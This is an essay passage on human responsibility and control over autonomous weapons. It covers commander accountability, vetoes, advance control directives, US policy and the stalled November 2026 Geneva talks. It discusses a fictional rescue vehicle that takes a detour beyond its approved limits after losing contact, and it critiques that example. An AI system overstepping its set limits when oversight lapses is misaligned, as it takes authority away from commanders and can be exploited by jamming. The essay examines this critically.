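Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with letting machines send people to their deaths, because it seems to express the idea that machines are better or more important than people. Pilots don't seem to feel demeaned when Auto-GCAS takes the controls, but it does so to save them, so their reaction is a poor guide to how soldiers would feel about an order that might kill them. Sparrow and Henschke also point out that anyone who thinks machines must never give people orders will find it hard to explain why machines may kill people, a difficulty that many defenders of autonomous weapons would have to address.

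### Responsibility that stays with the commander

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that when soldiers die on a machine's orders, the commander is always to blame, because a commander can delegate a task but never the responsibility for it. US Navy Regulations already treat captains this way. If a ship collides with another through negligence while the captain is asleep, the Navy relieves her of command, because her job included building a crew that could sail safely without her.

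Filler worries more about leaders who use machines to feel innocent than about machines that seize control. He calls this a "moral car wash," in which layers of scores and checks let a commander experience a killing as something the system approved. A detailed log of the software's actions doesn't prevent this, because it records how a decision came about without making anyone answer for it. He therefore wants commanders to understand a system before they use it. Those who can't explain when and why it is reliable haven't earned the right to delegate lethal action to it, and a simpler, more predictable weapon may be better.

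Filler accepts that a commander who rejects a more accurate system to keep a clear conscience is also responsible for the avoidable deaths that follow, and so does not argue for banning military AI.

The sleeping captain shows how an institution can hold someone responsible, but losing a command is very different from going to prison. In international criminal law, command responsibility makes superiors liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine can't do because it can't form criminal intent. A prosecutor would instead have to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was criminal, perhaps because she knew it couldn't distinguish soldiers from civilians.

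If a carefully tested weapon fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one who has committed a crime. Filler blames any such gap in responsibility on institutions rather than technology, and ordinary missiles also go astray without anyone committing a crime. But AI could make these cases more common, because its failures are harder to predict. Armies might also unfairly blame whoever was nearest. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) warns about soldiers who take the blame even though the system left them without the knowledge or ability to act differently.

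According to Devitt's summary of its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross is mainly concerned that users struggle to anticipate and limit what autonomous weapons will do. It wants to require that people supervise these weapons effectively and be able to step in and deactivate them in time. It would also ban autonomous weapons that select and attack people. Aegis in Auto-Special could probably meet the supervision requirement when it fires at missiles, since the crew watches it and holds a key that stops it. The ban would cover a drone that hunts infantry by itself, however accurate it was.

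### Why a last-second veto may not help

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks this kind of supervision is least reliable where people most want it. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. When a white van appears, they have to judge it by its route, timing and behaviour. He argues that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

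Either way, somebody has to decide how to balance the risk of hitting a harmless van against the risk of missing a real attack. If *p* is the probability that the van is a threat, *C* is the harm done by striking a harmless one and *M* is the harm done by missing a real one, striking does less expected harm than waiting when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If striking a harmless van is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. A tired soldier might act at 60% one hour and 90% the next, while software can apply the same threshold every time. Santoro wants senior people to decide beforehand how to weigh the two mistakes, openly and within the law. Operators would then watch for signs that the system was failing generally, instead of approving or vetoing each strike.

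The argument for consistency is good, but software can apply the right threshold to a wrong probability. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition initially relied on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. Santoro answers that people also struggle with unfamiliar situations. That is true, but a confused person may notice the confusion and hold fire, while a model can give a wrong answer with a high probability.

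In arguing against the veto, he also assumes that the operator knows no more than the system. But a soldier who has just heard on the radio that an ambulance crew is using a white van has a good reason to override the system. The same point follows mathematically from the off-switch models.

Santoro doesn't discuss the harm that can occur before monitoring reveals a problem. Suppose that software wrongly strikes 2% of harmless vans in the region where engineers tested it, but 20% in a new one. Two wrong strikes among the first ten harmless vans would be a clear warning, because the chance of at least two at the old rate is less than 2%. But the warning would come only after the system had hit both vans and someone had found out that they were harmless.

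Santoro and Filler agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both think the important decisions come before the weapon is in use, and neither relies on stopping it at the last second. Filler insists more strongly that a commander must then judge whether the system suits the specific operation. Santoro's article does not measure how often operators' vetoes help, so it supports testing vetoes rather than abolishing them.

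### Keeping command and delegating control

Advocates of *meaningful human control* want people to have a real influence over what a weapon does. The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues find four common elements in the literature:

- operators have the training and information to make good decisions
- operators have the means and the time to intervene
- designers have tested the system enough for it to be predictable
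- someone is accountable for it from design to retirement

DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt this standard for targeting, and argues that it already follows it in a disjointed way.

Hepworth and colleagues think the standard limits autonomous systems too much, especially by requiring that people be able to intervene. An operator who must be able to step in at any moment needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and slows down a machine bought for its speed. They propose *meaningful human command* instead, modelled on how many Western armies treat junior officers. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to do the task.

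Their example is a fictional robot vehicle that must carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers the commander a fast but exposed route, a partly hidden one, and a slow one with the most cover. She picks the partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a route change would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify her with a recommendation. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message hasn't arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander gets the message partway through the detour and approves.

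Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's detour as the kind of initiative a good subordinate would show, and for a rescue it probably is. But the vehicle acted outside its approved limits, and later approval doesn't mean anyone had authorised the detour when it began. If losing contact lets a machine relax its limits, an enemy can expand the machine's authority by jamming its radio. Under the same rule, losing contact could permit an armed vehicle to attack.

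Commanders can fix this by deciding what the machine should do when nobody answers. The order could have allowed detours of up to 10% if the link failed, or required the vehicle to wait under cover. An armed vehicle might keep driving but hold its fire. This makes the proposal workable, but the commander again has to foresee which limits will matter, which is the difficulty the proposal was meant to ease.

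### Accepting responsibility beforehand

Devitt's chapter suggests doing that planning through an *advance control directive*, which a commander would sign before a mission. The directive would set out what an autonomous system may do when the commander can't intervene, and the commander would accept responsibility for it. The chapter compares this to an advance care directive, which a patient signs to tell doctors what treatment to give once the patient can no longer decide.

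The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions and limits the commander has approved, and who is responsible for each function. It would also record her aims and how much risk she accepts. She would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, using simulations that run at a human pace. The simulations would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speed up an underwater patrol on which nothing happens for weeks.

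Aegis crews already do something similar when they draft and test doctrine statements before a deployment. Devitt's version would add a fuller record of the commander's reasoning, which investigators could use if something went wrong. Devitt argues in the chapter that if an autonomous weapon is ever justified, someone should have to write down why, without endorsing any particular weapon.

Advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine, as Devitt acknowledges. They have helped some patients, but many studies have failed to link them to better outcomes, because a patient's condition changes faster than the plan. War is at least as unpredictable. A directive that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether civilians are nearby or the radio works, has to cover 1,024 combinations. With 20 conditions, there are more than a million. No commander can consider them all, so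 she has to approve general rules, and some of their results will surprise her.

A commander's signature also justifies less than a patient's, because a patient can consent to risks to her own body, but a commander can't consent for the people her weapon might hit. The directive can establish who is responsible for an attack, but not that the attack is permissible.

A directive settles some cases more clearly than others. If the system causes harm that the commander foresaw and accepted, she is responsible. If the system breaks the directive, investigators can look at its designers, testers and maintainers as well. The hard case is a system that follows every rule and still does something nobody expected. A directive could cover even this by making the commander accept that risk in writing, which might at least lead her to keep the mission short and the area small.

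### What the law requires now

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. The law of war still applies to the people who use them, who must attack only military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Countries that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether using new weapons would be lawful.

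The main US rule is the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify when or how people must exercise it. A commander could satisfy the directive by approving targets one by one or by approving a well-tested set of rules. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent. The directive is only departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress.

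International talks on autonomous weapons take place in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer phrase allows for the different kinds of control needed for a ship shooting down missiles and a drone over a city. It is also vague enough that a government could call almost any arrangement appropriate.

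The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference that could have started negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of such rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, reports how the text weakened.

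| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Alternatives under discussion included "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
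| Saturday, final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to Russian and American opposition. The final text commits governments to keep talking but doesn't settle what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding. The phrase about human judgement and control therefore still has no legal force of its own.

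Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them might still put pressure on their allies and on arms manufacturers, but it wouldn't bind two of the countries whose weapons matter most.

### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system can attack. Defensive systems that need to respond faster would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress.

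The figure comes partly from a laboratory study of how long drivers need to take in a traffic scene. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that people understand very little in less than about three seconds, and that extra time helps less after about seven. A driver only has to see where the other cars are, but a weapons operator may have to work out whether a vehicle is hostile, which can depend on information that isn't on the screen.

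The group's own account suggests that five seconds is too short. The group writes that an operator with ten seconds or less can't take in a machine's recommendation and override it. It cites the two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, but neither is a good example. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. In the F/A-18 case, the officer didn't know that readying a launcher would fire it, and a few more seconds wouldn't have changed that.

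The law's effect would depend largely on what happens if nobody answers within the five seconds. If the weapon then fires, the operator has only a short time to veto the strike. Human approval is required only if the weapon holds fire. The group says it wants people in the loop, which implies approval, but a minimum delay alone doesn't guarantee it. The effect would also depend on whether the windows can overlap. If 20 targets appear together and one operator has the same five seconds for all of them, each gets a quarter of a second. Even if the windows can't overlap, one operator could approve 720 targets an hour.

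The third is which weapons the rule would affect. Missile defence, where five seconds could be fatal, is exempt. Strikes on buildings can usually wait for minutes or hours, so five seconds adds almost nothing, and officers might start to treat the legal minimum as enough. That leaves weapons such as drones that hunt moving vehicles. When the drones lose contact with their operators, nobody can use the five seconds, so commanders would need a waiver in the situation where the group thinks the military case for autonomy is strongest.

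The waiver may be the most useful part because it would make commanders justify removing people from a decision and tell Congress when they had done so. For the rest, lawmakers could set a standard based on results. Testers could slip wrong targets into realistic exercises and measure how many the operators stop. If operators stopped 10% of the errors in five seconds and 80% in two minutes, Congress would have a much better basis for choosing a number, or different numbers for different weapons.

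### Disagreements that better machines would not settle

Some disputes over machines in command are about facts. Suppose years of testing and combat showed that an AI killed fewer civilians and lost fewer soldiers than the best human staffs, even when enemies tried to deceive it. That would answer the fear that machines will waste soldiers' lives, which Sparrow and Henschke regard as a doubt about effectiveness. It would also answer much of the Red Cross's concern about unpredictable effects. If overrides by human operators made the results worse, Santoro would be right about them.

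The argument from dignity would remain even if algorithms were more accurate. Filler reports the view that being killed by a person is tragic, while being "processed and terminated by an algorithm" is an indignity. The usual reply is that the people whose lives a more accurate algorithm saves would probably accept the indignity. If a machine cut civilian deaths from 100 to 50, banning it for the sake of dignity would lead to 50 more deaths, which is very hard to defend. If it cut them from 100 to 99, a country could reasonably decide that having humans make the decision mattered more than saving one life. Better performance therefore doesn't refute the argument from dignity, but it makes acting on it harder to justify.

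Responsibility would remain a problem too, but governments could solve it without better machines. They can name an officer who answers for each system, compensate victims when nobody is to blame, and refuse to field a weapon until someone accepts responsibility for it.

People could also disagree about which machine is better. If one AI would lose 5 soldiers and kill 20 civilians in an operation, and another would lose 10 soldiers and kill 10 civilians, testing can't show which one to use. An army has to decide how much risk its soldiers should take to protect civilians, even if it does so by accepting the supplier's default settings.
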